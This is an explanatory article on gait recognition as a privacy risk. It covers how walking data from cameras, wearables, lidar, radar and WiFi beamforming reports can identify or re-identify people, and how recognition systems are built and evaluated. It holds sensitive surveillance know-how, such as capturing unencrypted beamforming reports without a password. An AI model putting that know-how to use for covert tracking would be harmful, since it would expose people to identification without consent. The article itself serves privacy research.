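# Gait as an Identifier: Re-identification Risk and Legal Treatment of Movement Data

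## Gait data and how it can identify a person

Gait is a person's manner of walking, including posture and the timing of limb movements. Two people of the same height walking at the same speed can still differ in step length, arm swing and trunk lean, and some of these differences recur whenever they walk. Gait recognition uses the recurring differences to identify a walker. This matters for privacy because people walk in view of others every day, and hospitals, researchers and makers of wearable devices hold recordings of walking that they collected for other purposes.

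Gait data is any recording from which someone could recover how a person walked. Video is the obvious example, but *OptiGait-LGBM* (2025), a study of matching walkers between places that no single camera covers, also lists floor sensors and sensors worn on the body. Phones and smartwatches usually contain one kind of worn sensor, an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed and direction many times a second. For *MultiGait* (2026), Todt, Dissert and colleagues recorded 199 people with eight kinds of remote sensor at once: an ordinary video camera, a depth camera (which measures the distance to each point in view), two infrared cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar, and two ways of reading a WiFi signal. WiFi can record gait because a body moving near a transmitter and a receiver alters the radio wave that passes between them. City planners and manufacturers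 often propose such sensors as private alternatives to video because the output does not look like a photograph.

Fingerprint recognition requires a finger on a reader, and face recognition requires a visible, reasonably sharp face. Nixon and Carter, in *Automatic Recognition by Gait* (2006), point out that gait remains usable when a person fills too few pixels for other methods or when something hides the face. Isaac, Elias and colleagues, in *Trait of Gait* (2019), note that the walker need not cooperate or, in principle, even know that anyone is watching. Wearable devices add a different kind of exposure because the walker carries the sensor, often all day, and whoever receives the data may be able to observe them.

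Gait is also less fixed than a fingerprint. Isaac and colleagues list factors that alter it, including the walking surface, footwear, injury, tiredness, mood, ageing and a heavy bag. A long coat may leave the walk itself unchanged but still change the silhouette, the black-and-white outline of the walker that many systems extract from each video frame. People can also change their walk on purpose, at least for a while, although Vidal and Lacquaniti (2021), in *Perceptual-motor styles*, consider gait difficult to imitate or disguise. They also caution that nobody can prove a human characteristic is unique to one person without checking everyone else in the world. The realistic aim is therefore to tell one person from the others who might plausibly be in question.

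A person's gait signature is whatever in a recording of their walk distinguishes them from other people. It can include more than movement. Todt and colleagues warn that software sold as gait recognition may rely partly on body shape, and that researchers often cannot tell how much.

### From moving dots to automated recognition

Research on recognising people by their gait began with human observers. In the early 1970s the psychologist Gunnar Johansson devised the point-light display, a film that shows only small lights attached to a person's main joints. A still frame looks like scattered dots, but viewers see a person walking once the dots move. Cutting and Kozlowski used this method in *Recognizing friends by their walk* (1977) to hide hair, clothes, face and other familiar cues, and found that viewers could still recognise themselves and people they knew.

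Viewers in the 1977 experiment picked the right walker from six friends 38% of the time, compared with about 17% by guessing, according to Lander and Bennetts's 2025 review, *Something in the way they move*. Vidal and Lacquaniti describe human performance with such displays as often only slightly above chance, and it falls to chance when the film is upside down. They also observe that a viewer's failure does not show that the information is missing from the film, and a computer might extract more of it.

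Attempts to identify people by gait from video followed in the 1990s, when computers became able to process sequences of images. Niyogi and Adelson (1994), in *Analyzing and Recognizing Walking Figures in XYT*, treated a video as a block with two dimensions of space and one of time. Someone who walks across the picture leaves a braided pattern in that block, and the outline of the braid varies from one walker to the next. Isaac and colleagues report that the method recognised up to 83% of the sequences in a set of 26 showing five people. Little and Boyd, in *Recognizing People by Their Gait*, measured the rhythm of movement in different parts of the figure and reached a recognition rate of up to 95% with six people. Samples this small are weak evidence of how well a method would work on a large group, an objection Isaac and colleagues raise against the early work in general.

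Larger collections came out of Human ID at a Distance, a programme the US Department of Defense's research agency ran from 2000 to 2004. One dataset from that period holds 1,870 video sequences of 122 people walking outdoors on grass and concrete, many of them in two types of shoe. In 2006, Nixon and Carter reported identification rates above 90% when the stored and new recordings were made in similar conditions. The rates usually fell when clothing, shoes or the walking surface changed.

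### How researchers measure recognition

Percentages like these depend heavily on the task behind them, as an invented example shows. Ten colleagues each walk once down a corridor on Monday, and someone stores the ten recordings with names attached. These stored recordings of known people are called the gallery. On Tuesday each colleague walks down the corridor again, and each new recording is called a probe. Software reduces every recording to a list of numbers, compares each probe with each gallery entry, and gives each pair a similarity score from 0 to 100. Of the 100 pairs, 10 show the same person in both recordings and 90 show two different people.

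Verification means checking whether two recordings come from the same person. For example, when someone at a locked door claims to be Anna, the software compares their walk only with Anna's stored recording and accepts the claim if the similarity score reaches a chosen threshold. The software can wrongly reject the real Anna, which is a missed match, or accept someone else as Anna, which is a false match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly accepts.

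Identification means finding which of many people a recording belongs to. The software ranks everyone in the gallery by similarity to the probe. If the right colleague comes first for eight of the ten probes, rank-1 accuracy is 80%. A rank-1 figure means little without the size of the gallery. Guessing would give 10% with ten colleagues but 1% with a hundred, and the larger gallery would also contain many more people who happen to walk like the person in the probe.

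So far every probe has come from someone in the gallery, which researchers call a closed-set search. If a courier who has never been recorded walks down the corridor, a closed-set search still returns the most similar colleague, which must be wrong. In an open-set search the person may not be in the gallery, so the software should return a name only when the best score reaches the threshold. *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) treats open-set search as the general case, with verification and closed-set identification as special cases.

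The table gives invented results for the ten colleagues at three thresholds. The last column shows the chance that the courier matches at least one of them. That chance is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of people in the gallery, assuming for simplicity that the comparisons are independent.

| Threshold | Missed matches | False matches | Chance that a stranger matches someone |
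|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 of 10 | 27 of 90 (30%) | 97% |
| 60 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 65% |
| 80 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 90 (about 1%) | 11% |

At a threshold of 60 the two kinds of error are equally frequent, so the equal error rate is 10%. Researchers like this measure because it summarises a method's performance in one number and does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold, but it does not show whether a threshold of 60 would be sensible in use. A search that flags two strangers in three is of little use, so an operator would probably prefer 80 and accept that three of the ten colleagues go unrecognised. Phillips and colleagues stress that in any real system, raising the threshold unavoidably reduces both false alarms and correct identifications. Even at 80, if the gallery grows to a hundred people and the false match rate stays the same, the chance that the courier matches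 someone rises from 11% to about 67%.

Most published figures come from closed-set tests, in which everyone searched for is in the gallery, according to *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a study of face recognition. Real deployments also encounter people who are not in the gallery, and some developers now train systems for this harder task. The system in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), which combines face, body shape and gait, is trained on simulated searches in which some probes have no match in the gallery.

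The time between recordings matters at least as much. A session is one recording occasion, on one day, with the same clothes, shoes and equipment. If the ten colleagues had made both of their recordings on Monday afternoon, the software could have matched a coat or a pair of boots and seemed to recognise a walk. Todt and colleagues measured this effect with 199 people. When training and test recordings came from one session, the best program for each sensor identified more than 99% of walks correctly, except for radar, where the best result exceeded 80%. They then invited everyone back three to four months after the first session, and 64 people came at least once. When the software was tested on a session not used in training, no combination of program and sensor exceeded 80%. Software using cameras or lidar could still identify most walks correctly, but with radar or WiFi it did hardly better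 than guessing.

It is not clear how much of the drop is due to the software and how much to the walks themselves. Todt and colleagues leave both explanations open and expect improvement now that suitable data exist. For assessing privacy risk, a figure of 99% from a single session is not an estimate of how often a system would recognise the same person at a later date.

### Three harms and what an observer needs for each

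*Being recognised in public.* To name a passer-by from their gait, an observer needs a sensor where the person walks, a gallery of named walking recordings, and software to compare the two. The gallery is likely to be the hardest to obtain, since passport offices hold photographs of faces, not recordings of people walking. The search is open-set because most passers-by will not be in the gallery, and an error can harm someone with no connection to the matter. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* cites false arrests in which the top face recognition match was not the person the police were looking for.

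An observer can follow someone from place to place without knowing their name. Two sensors and a way to compare their recordings are enough to establish that the same person was at a station and later entered a clinic. The observer may learn the name afterwards, for instance when the person shows a pass. *OptiGait-LGBM* and other computer-vision papers call this matching across cameras "re-identification". In privacy research, the word usually refers to a different harm, described next.

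Re-identification can mean attaching a name, or an existing record, to data from which someone removed the name. Suppose a hospital shares accelerometer recordings from a patient study, with codes in place of names. An employer has a named recording of one of those patients, perhaps from a company fitness scheme, and looks for the closest match in the hospital's data. The employer needs only the two datasets and a method that produces comparable signatures from both, with no camera or access to the patient. If the employer knows that the patient took part in the study, the search is closed-set and therefore easier.

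The gait recording itself may be less useful to the employer than the information stored with it, such as a diagnosis. Even a dataset built purely for recognition research can contain many personal details. Todt and colleagues collected each participant's age, gender, hair and skin colour, nationality, shoe size, height and weight. They share recordings only of the 183 people who agreed to this, and only with researchers who complete an access form that restricts redistribution.

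An observer can infer a private trait from one recording of a person's walk, using a model trained on other people's walks labelled with that trait. The observer needs neither a gallery nor the person's name. Human viewers can make crude inferences without a model. *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification* cites a meta-analysis in which viewers of point-light films judged a walker's sex correctly 66% of the time from the side and 71% from the front or at an angle, compared with about half by guessing.

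Software infers some traits from gait more reliably than others. In tests by Todt and colleagues, models inferred gender reliably from all the cameras and from lidar, but rarely did better than chance at sorting people into five age bands. The participants were all between 18 and 34, so the bands were close together, and the result does not rule out inferring age from gait. Gait can also reveal information about health, which is more sensitive, because some illnesses and injuries change how people move. A wrong inference can also cause harm, for example if an insurer mistakes a temporary limp for a lasting condition and raises the price of cover.

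## How a recording of walking becomes an embedding

Gait recognition software uses a trained model, the encoder, to turn each recording into a list of numbers called a gait embedding, so that similar walks get similar lists. The software compares embeddings rather than recordings because two videos of the same person differ in length, lighting and distance from the camera, and most of the picture shows things other than the walker.

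Most systems record the walk, isolate the walker, cut the recording into strides or short runs of frames, encode those pieces as an embedding, and compare that embedding with stored ones. The details depend on the sensor. Suppose Anna, one of the ten colleagues in the earlier example, walks past a video camera in the corridor while wearing a smartwatch. Software can turn the video into silhouettes or a moving skeleton, or work from the watch's acceleration readings alone.

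### From video to silhouettes

*MMGait* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 1,015 people walking past five kinds of sensor, describes the usual way to isolate a walker in video. Tracking software draws a box around Anna in each frame, and another program marks every pixel in the box as person or background. The result is Anna's silhouette, without her face, the colours of her clothes or the corridor.

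The software then scales every silhouette to the same size, so that Anna does not appear to grow as she approaches the camera. A common format is 64 by 44 pixels with 30 frames per training sequence, a total of 84,480 black or white pixels. *RobustGait* (2025), a comparison of six silhouette-based systems, uses this format almost throughout, and so does *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition* (2026).

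Thirty frames may cover only a small part of a long recording. *GAITSNIPPET* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the whole recording into segments of about 16 frames, roughly one gait cycle (the time from one step of the left foot to its next). During training, it uses a few random frames from some of the segments, which saves computation and varies the training data. It uses every frame when matching a probe to a gallery.

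The encoder is a neural network that computes many image features from each silhouette. In *GAITSNIPPET*, the encoder keeps the highest value each feature reaches during the walk, then divides the result into horizontal strips from head to feet. Each strip gets a list of numbers, and together these lists are Anna's embedding. Older systems often combined all the silhouettes into a single picture before extracting features, which was simpler but lost fine detail.

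### From video to a skeleton

The same footage can also yield the positions of Anna's joints. *Scoliosis5K* (2026), a dataset for detecting curvature of the spine from a person's walk, stores each frame as a colour picture, a silhouette and a skeleton of 17 body points. *Learning Gait Representations with Noisy Multi-Task Learning* (Cosma and Radoi, 2022) uses only skeletons. Its software estimates 18 points in each frame and records each point's horizontal position, vertical position and confidence score, which makes 54 numbers per frame. The software discards skeletons with low confidence, particularly at the feet, and cuts the rest into sequences of 48 frames, or about two gait cycles.

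Next, it removes Anna's position and apparent size from the data. For each joint at (*x*, *y*), it computes

*x*′ = (*x* − *x*<sub>pelvis</sub>) / shoulder width

*y*′ = (*y* − *y*<sub>pelvis</sub>) / distance from neck to pelvis

Say Anna's ankle appears 30 pixels to the right of the pelvis and 180 pixels below it, the shoulders are 40 pixels apart, and the neck is 100 pixels above the pelvis. The ankle's new position is (30/40, 180/100), or (0.75, 1.8). If Anna stood nearer the camera and every distance in the picture doubled, the result would be the same. This step removes overall size but keeps some body proportions, although Cosma and Radoi say it removes both height and proportions. Someone with long legs and a short torso still gets a larger second number than someone with the opposite build.

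The encoder is a transformer, a type of network that can use information from every other frame when it computes the numbers for each frame. It produces 256 numbers per frame and averages each of them over the walk. A final layer turns these averages into an embedding of 256 numbers.

Ye, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *BiggerGait* that silhouettes hide the body's internal structure, for instance where an arm passes in front of the trunk, while skeletons discard the body's shape. Skeletons also depend on accurate joint estimates, and Cosma and Radoi note that current software has difficulty detecting small movements at a distance.

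### From a watch to acceleration

A watch records only the movement of the arm it is strapped to, so the software has no background to remove, but it must find the periods of walking and account for the way the watch is turned. *Inertial Sensor-Based Gait Recognition* (Sprager and Juric, 2015), a review of work with wearable motion sensors, reports that a few tens of readings per second are enough for ordinary walking. Consumer devices often take readings at uneven intervals, so the software usually has to estimate evenly spaced values first.

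*Gait-Based Identification Using Deep Recurrent Neural Networks and Acceleration Patterns* (Peinado-Contreras and Munoz-Organero, 2020) used a phone in a trouser pocket, but the same steps also work for a watch. The phone measured acceleration along three axes about 50 times a second. Averaging the readings over several seconds largely cancels the jolts of walking and leaves gravity, which shows which way is down. If Anna's average reading is (0, 6, 8), dividing it by its length, 10, gives the direction of gravity as (0, 0.6, 0.8). A reading of (1, 9, 12) as her foot lands has a vertical component of 0 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 12 = 15.

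The software keeps only this vertical component and cuts it into three-second windows of 150 readings each. Each window of Anna's walk is now a sequence of 150 numbers, which a neural network can process in order. If the sensor is on her wrist instead of in her pocket, the numbers also reflect arm swing, and the estimate of gravity is less steady because the forearm turns during each swing.

### Comparing two embeddings

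Once the encoder has turned two walks into lists of the same length, comparing them is simple arithmetic. A common measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists when they are treated as arrows from the same starting point:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The fraction equals 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

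This example uses embeddings of only two numbers to keep the arithmetic short. Anna's walk gives (0.6, 0.8) on Monday and (0.8, 0.6) on Tuesday, and a walk by her colleague Ben gives (0.28, 0.96). All three arrows have length 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1 and can be ignored. Anna's two walks have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Anna's Monday walk and Ben's walk have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.936. Anna's Tuesday walk is the closer match to her Monday walk, but only by 0.024, and a different pair of shoes might be enough to reverse the order.

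Other systems measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists, where a smaller distance means a closer match. For arrows of length 1, both measures rank matches in the same order.

### How training separates people

An untrained encoder produces numbers that have little to do with identity. To train it, researchers need a loss, a formula that gives a high number when the embeddings are bad and a low number when they are good. The triplet loss uses three recordings at a time: an anchor *A*, a positive *P* from the same person, and a negative *N* from someone else. With *d* for distance, the loss is

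*L* = max(0, *d*(*A*, *P*) − *d*(*A*, *N*) + *m*)

The researchers choose the margin *m*. The loss falls to zero only when the other person's walk is farther from the anchor than the same person's walk by at least that margin. In the example, Anna's Monday walk is the anchor, Anna's Tuesday walk is the positive, Ben's walk is the negative, and the margin is 0.2. The table shows the loss before and after a change in the encoder moves Ben's embedding. For simplicity, Anna's two embeddings do not move.

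| | Ben's embedding | Distance between Anna's walks | Distance from Anna (Monday) to Ben | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.283 | 0.358 | 0.125 |
| After | (0, 1) | 0.283 | 0.632 | 0 |

Before the change, Anna already ranked above Ben, but the loss was positive because the gap was smaller than the margin. The change lowered the cosine similarity between Anna's Monday walk and Ben's from 0.936 to 0.8.

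A training program adjusts the encoder's internal settings, which changes every embedding at once rather than one by itself, and repeats this over a great many triplets. The encoder learns to respond to whatever recurs in one person's recordings and differs between people, whether or not it is movement. A coat worn in both recordings lowers the loss just as effectively as a distinctive stride would, so the choice of training recordings matters as much as the loss formula.

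Many systems add a second loss, called cross-entropy. During training, an extra output layer gives each person in the training set a probability of being the walker, and the loss is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability given to the actual walker. The loss falls from 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 to 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. *GAITSNIPPET* and *RobustGait* both combine cross-entropy with the triplet loss.

*BiggerGait* also uses the two losses together, but it starts from colour video. It passes each frame to a large vision model pretrained on general images and takes the output of 12 of its layers. It uses the last of these to find the walker's outline and blank the background, then sends each layer's output to a gait network. To compare two walks, it measures the Euclidean distance between them for each layer and averages the 12 results. Middle layers were more useful than the last one. With a small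 version of the vision model DINOv2, average accuracy on a dataset with many changes of clothing was 89.5% using the sixth layer alone and 80.9% using the last.

Colour video contains more information about the body than a silhouette does, but also more about clothes. *BiggerGait*'s main dataset shows people in different outfits, with faces and shoes masked, which makes it harder for the encoder to lower its loss by matching clothes.

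### Naming known people and comparing strangers

Some gait systems are classifiers, which can identify only the people they were trained on. Peinado-Contreras and Munoz-Organero trained one on 15 people. Its last layer gives each of them a probability, and the 15 probabilities always add up to 1. If a sixteenth person picks up the phone, the highest probability still goes to one of the original 15. Adding the new person requires changing the last layer and training again.

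The classifier was right more than 97% of the time in most runs, but this is a single-session result. The researchers randomly assigned 70% of each person's three-second windows to training and 30% to testing, so both sets came from the same ten-minute walk.

An encoder can compare people who were not in its training data because it outputs a position rather than a name. For *MMGait*, Hou and colleagues trained encoders on 300 people and tested them on the other 715. An operator can add someone to the gallery by running one recording through the encoder and storing the embedding, without further training. The two designs overlap, since developers can train a classifier with cross-entropy and then remove its output layer to leave an encoder.

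The difference matters for privacy. To build a classifier that recognises Anna, an observer needs labelled recordings of her before training starts. With an encoder, one labelled recording may be enough, and someone else can have trained the encoder on other people.

### Training without names

Labelling walks by identity is slow. Cosma and Radoi report that one large video dataset took 20 workers three months to label. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train encoders on unlabelled recordings.

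One solution is contrastive learning, which treats two pieces of the same recording as a matching pair. Ye, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Silhouette-based Gait Foundation Model*, applied it to more than two million silhouette sequences from 12 public datasets. The largest version of their encoder, FoundationGait, has about 130 million parameters. For each sequence, the training program takes two non-overlapping clips and adjusts the encoder so that their embeddings have a high cosine similarity to each other and a lower one to the embeddings of clips from other sequences. It also cuts some clips into two, four or eight horizontal strips and processes each strip separately, because larger models otherwise tended to lose the differences between body parts.

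FoundationGait was trained without identity labels, but it can match people who were not in its training data, with a rank-1 accuracy of 48.0% among 1,000 people filmed in a supermarket. Two clips from the same recording nearly always show the same person, so the program effectively learns from identity labels it creates itself.

Masked autoencoding trains an encoder without matching pairs. The training program hides part of a movement, such as one second of a three-second acceleration window or the left leg in ten frames of a skeleton. The encoder turns the visible part into an embedding, and a second network, the decoder, uses the embedding to fill in what is missing. The loss is typically the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. After training, developers usually discard the decoder and keep the encoder. VideoMAE, which *Scoliosis5K* mentions among the general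 video models relevant to gait research, is trained this way on video with most of the picture hidden.

Identifying information can still end up in the embedding because it helps the decoder guess the missing second. Suppose Anna takes 120 steps a minute and lands heavily on her right foot, while the average person in the training data takes 110 steps and lands evenly. A decoder that filled Anna's missing second with an average walk would put the peaks in the wrong places and at the wrong heights. It can do better if the embedding carries over her rhythm and asymmetry from the two visible seconds, which are also the kinds of detail that distinguish her from other people.

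The embedding will probably also reflect other things that stay constant within a recording, such as the shoes, the floor and how tightly the watch is strapped. Training does nothing to make the embeddings of Anna's Monday and Tuesday walks similar, so a simple comparison of embeddings may work poorly across days. But someone with a modest number of named recordings could train a small additional model to pick out the parts of the embedding that persist from day to day. Training without identity labels is therefore only weak evidence that an embedding is anonymous.

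### What other sensors measure

A depth camera captures details that a silhouette flattens, such as the shape of the chest or the forward reach of a leg. The depth camera in *MMGait* works up to about 10 metres away. Lidar captures similar information from farther away, and the *MMGait* scanner has a range of 100 metres. The scanner outputs a cloud of points in space. To isolate the walker, the software keeps only the points above the walking route, then removes the ground and any stray points.

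A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm skin and clothing give off, so it can show a walker's outline in complete darkness. Hou and colleagues list one older thermal dataset, with 153 people filmed at night. *MMGait*'s own infrared camera instead records near-infrared light that the body reflects, and its pictures look more like ordinary black-and-white video.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, which show how far away a body part is and how fast it is moving towards or away from the sensor. A swinging leg therefore produces different echoes from a steady trunk. The radar in *MMGait* returned far fewer points than lidar and, when used alone, was much worse than the cameras at identifying people.

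Embeddings from different sensors are not automatically comparable, even when the sensors recorded the same walk. Hou and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of sensors so that, for example, a silhouette from a video camera could be matched against a gallery of lidar recordings. The correct person ranked first in 59.6% of searches when people carried a backpack, but in only 24.8% when they had changed clothes.

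### Identifying people from WiFi reports

WiFi equipment can detect people's movements, although it was not designed to. Each transmission starts with a pattern that the receiver already knows. The receiver compares this pattern with what arrives to work out how much each frequency has weakened and shifted in phase on the way. These measurements, called channel state information, change as a passing walker's legs, arms and trunk move.

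Reading channel state information requires modified software that exists for only a few WiFi cards. Beamforming, introduced with WiFi 5, makes similar information much easier to obtain. An access point with several antennas can direct its signal towards a laptop or phone, but it first needs to know how the signal reaches that device. The device therefore sends back a compressed, unencrypted summary called a beamforming report. Anyone in range with an ordinary WiFi card can record the reports from all connected devices without the network password. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) cites earlier work that used such reports to detect through a wall whether a room was occupied, and to infer what someone was typing.

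*BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) tested whether the reports could also identify people. The study recorded 197 volunteers walking through a WiFi field, with receiving antennas in four positions, one of them in the next room. Each person walked normally 20 times in both directions, and then 10 times each with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and at a faster pace. Because of technical problems, beamforming data was usable for only 161 people. A normal walk produced about 40 reports, each with 740 numbers.

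The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of each person's normal walks and tested it on the remaining 20%. It identified the right person 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.4% for a similar classifier that used channel state information from 170 people. Accuracy with beamforming reports stayed above 90% when the classifier was trained on only a fifth of the walks. The classifier also worked for the other walking styles, although less well for fast walking and the turnstile.

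Such a high figure could mean that the classifier had recognised something about the room at the time of each recording. To check, the researchers gave it recordings of the empty room made between participants. If it had learned the state of the room, its two best guesses should often have included the person who had just left or was about to enter. They did only 2.34% of the time, which suggests that the information came mainly from the walker's body. The test cannot show how much came from movement and how much from build or clothing.

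The result depends heavily on the equipment staying in place. When the researchers trained the classifier on one antenna position and tested it on another, accuracy was usually below 5%. It was highest, at slightly above 25%, between two antennas at the same spot but different heights. Each person's walks also came from a single visit, and the classifier could not handle people it had not been trained on. An access point in a café could plausibly recognise a regular customer on a second pass the same day, but BFId does not show that this would work a month later or after someone had moved the furniture.

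Accuracy barely fell when Todt and colleagues deleted reports from the recordings, so sending fewer reports would probably offer little protection. Encrypting the reports would at least keep out eavesdroppers who lack the network password, but it would require a change to the WiFi standard, and the researchers warn that it could make devices incompatible with one another.

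## Which parts of a walk carry identity

Gait recognition software may identify people by their movement, posture, build or clothes. *Two Point Gait* (Lombardi, 2013) points out that gait is by definition motion, but many recognition methods rely heavily on body shape.

How long a gait signature lasts, and what would remove it, depends on whether it comes from clothing, body proportions or movement. A signature based on a coat is lost when the wearer takes the coat off. The ratio of leg length to height barely changes in adult life, and walking differently doesn't alter it. A signature based on movement would survive a change of clothes but perhaps not a knee injury.

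### What a silhouette shows besides movement

Scaling every silhouette to the same height hides a walker's height but keeps their proportions. In a silhouette 64 pixels high, the shoulders are 16 pixels wide for both a person 160 cm tall with 40 cm shoulders and a person 180 cm tall with 45 cm shoulders. But if a person is 160 cm tall with 45 cm shoulders, the shoulders are 18 pixels wide in every frame that shows them from the front.

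The outline also includes clothes and bags. A long coat widens it at the knees, a hood covers the neck, and a rucksack adds a bump to the back.

Suppose software can match recordings of Anna and Ben either by the width of their outline at the knees or by how far their arms swing. Anna wears a long coat on Monday, and Ben wears one on Tuesday. Software that relies on outline width can score well in a test recorded only on Monday, but it could confuse the two when it compares Monday's recordings with Tuesday's.

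| Recording | Width at the knees | Arm swing |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, Monday morning (gallery) | 16 pixels | 30° |
| Ben, Monday morning (gallery) | 11 pixels | 34° |
| Anna, Monday afternoon | 16 pixels | 33° |
| Ben, Monday afternoon | 11 pixels | 35° |
| Anna, Tuesday | 11 pixels | 31° |
| Ben, Tuesday | 16 pixels | 35° |

On Monday afternoon, matching by width identifies both people correctly, while matching by arm swing misidentifies Anna as Ben. A developer with only Monday's recordings would choose width. On Tuesday, matching by width misidentifies both people, while matching by arm swing identifies both correctly.

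### Separating build from movement

In a point-light display, the distances between the lights still show how long a person's limbs are. The psychologist Nikolaus Troje developed a way to separate this information about build from information about movement. Troje (2002) used it to study how people judge a walker's sex, and a later chapter, *Retrieving Information from Human Movement Patterns*, describes an improved version. It represents a walk as

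*P*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub> sin(*ωt*) + *q*<sub>1</sub> cos(*ωt*) + *p*<sub>2</sub> sin(2*ωt*) + *q*<sub>2</sub> cos(2*ωt*)

Here *P*(*t*) is the positions of 15 body points at time *t*, and *ω* depends on how many strides the walker takes per second. The first term, *p*<sub>0</sub>, is the walker's average pose, which includes limb lengths and shoulder width. The other terms describe how each point moves around that average, once or twice per stride. Together they capture more than 99% of the variation in a typical walk.

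Because the average pose is a separate term, Troje could give all 40 walkers the same average pose while keeping each walker's own movement. Troje also did the reverse, giving everyone the same movement but keeping their own build. A simple computer classifier misjudged the sex of 7.5% of walkers when it had all the information, and 17% once Troje had equalised their overall size. Removing the remaining differences in build did not change the error rate, but removing the differences in movement instead raised it to 27%.

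The 24 human observers also relied more on movement than on build, especially when viewing the walker from the side or at an angle. The swaps had less effect when the walker was seen from the front, and *Motion information plays only a secondary role in sex identification* argues that build matters more than movement in frontal views.

These results concern sex, and the cues that distinguish men from women may not distinguish one woman from another. Loula, Prasad and colleagues (2005) tested identity directly in *Recognizing People From Their Movement*, using point-light films of various actions. Viewers recognised themselves most accurately. They also recognised friends better than chance, but not strangers. They did no better than chance when the display was still, which suggests they relied on movement rather than the spacing of the dots.

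### Removing one feature at a time

Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, removed or altered one feature of a walk after another and measured how well a classifier could still identify the walker. They used existing motion-capture recordings of 57 young adults, each wearing 62 reflective markers that infrared cameras tracked in three dimensions. They resampled each person's 20 strides to 100 poses per stride, which removed differences in stride duration.

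The classifier was trained on 75% of each person's strides and had to identify the walker in the rest. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time. Hanisch and colleagues retrained the classifier from scratch after every change to the data. This matters because a classifier trained on complete data may ignore the arms if the legs are enough to identify the walker. Deleting the arms would then have no effect, even if they could identify the person on their own.

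They compared four kinds of feature:

- *Macro features* are the broad course of the movement, such as step length and speed.
- *Micro features* are the small deviations from that course.
- *Static features* are the layout of the body, as a single pose shows it.
- *Dynamic features* are the changes from one pose to the next.

They also removed individual body parts, or kept only one. The table shows the main results for identity.

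| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smoothed movement, without small variations | No loss |
| Small variations only | No loss, except with one of the settings tried |
| Stride with its amplitude or frequency set to the group average | No loss |
| Changes between poses only | No loss |
| 10 poses per stride instead of 100 | No loss |
| First pose of the stride only | 94% |
| Average pose only | 91% |
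| Legs only | 100% |
| Everything except the legs | 97% |
| Head only | Below 60% |
| Coordinates cut to the hundreds (1,437 becomes 1,400) | No loss |
| Coordinates cut to the thousands (1,437 becomes 1,000) | 77% |
| Only the last two digits of each coordinate (1,437 becomes 37) | About 2% |

Everyone could be identified from the legs alone, and identification from the rest of the body was almost as accurate. Hanisch and colleagues conclude that identity information is highly redundant. Body parts are connected, so the position of one helps predict the positions of the others, and software can often reconstruct a missing marker from those that remain. Hiding one feature is therefore unlikely to make a recording anonymous.

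Combining changes to the data usually reduced accuracy more than a single change did. The small variations alone were normally enough to identify a walker, but averaging them over the stride reduced accuracy to 45%, so their timing evidently matters. A few combinations had the opposite effect. For example, the classifier identified walkers from their heads more accurately when it used the changes between poses instead of full positions, which suggests that a head's small movements are more distinctive than its general path. The researchers caution that their figures are a lower bound, since a better classifier might recover more from the same altered data.

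The results for sex seem to contradict Troje's, because a single pose was almost as good as the full recording, while movement alone was somewhat worse. Body size may explain the difference. Troje found that size alone predicted sex very well and equalised it before comparing build with movement, whereas a single pose in the newer experiment still showed the person's height.

The changes between poses were enough to identify people, but those changes depend on build as well as movement, because a longer leg carries the foot further in each hundredth of a stride. Each person was also recorded in only one session. The markers probably stayed on throughout, so a marker taped slightly too high on someone's knee would have been too high in all 20 strides and could have helped identify them. The experiment shows that identity is spread across the whole recording of a walk, but not how much of it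 comes from movement or would still be there a month later.

### Two studies of other movements

Two studies from 2026 controlled for appearance or build more strictly, although neither concerned walking. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, collected 4,583 broadcast clips of 120 professional basketball players taking free throws. Everyone performed the same action at a similar level of skill. The researchers removed the background and scaled the clips to a common size, then trained separate networks on colour video, silhouettes and skeletons. In one test, the same jerseys could appear in training and test clips. In the other, each player wore a different jersey in the test clips. These are the results for one of the three networks, MViTv2:

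| Input | Jerseys can match | Jerseys differ |
|---|---|---|
| Colour video | 98.6% | 5.3% |
| Silhouettes | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| Skeletons | 97.8% | 94.0% |

The network trained on colour video relied on the jerseys, although the video contained all the movement visible in the silhouettes. It did so because of the task, not because it was unable to use movement. When Lei and colleagues trained a network on colour video to tell free throws from three-point shots, its output depended mainly on the moving parts of the body.

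It is harder to say how much of the remaining 89% or 94% comes from movement. Scaling a clip removes a player's absolute height but not the relative length of their arms. Lei and colleagues blurred the edges of the silhouettes and found that accuracy fell by only about one to three percentage points, which they take as evidence against reliance on fixed shape. But a blurred silhouette still shows whether someone has broad shoulders or long arms. Elsewhere they acknowledge that silhouettes preserve the body's outline and pose, and they do not call them "pure motion".

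In their tests with still pictures, an image network identified 77% of players from the silhouette in the first frame alone when jerseys could match. It reached 90% when given the same frames as the video networks, but as separate pictures. The video networks, which could also use the order of the frames, reached between 95% and 98%. Most of the identity information was therefore available without movement, from the players' build or posture.

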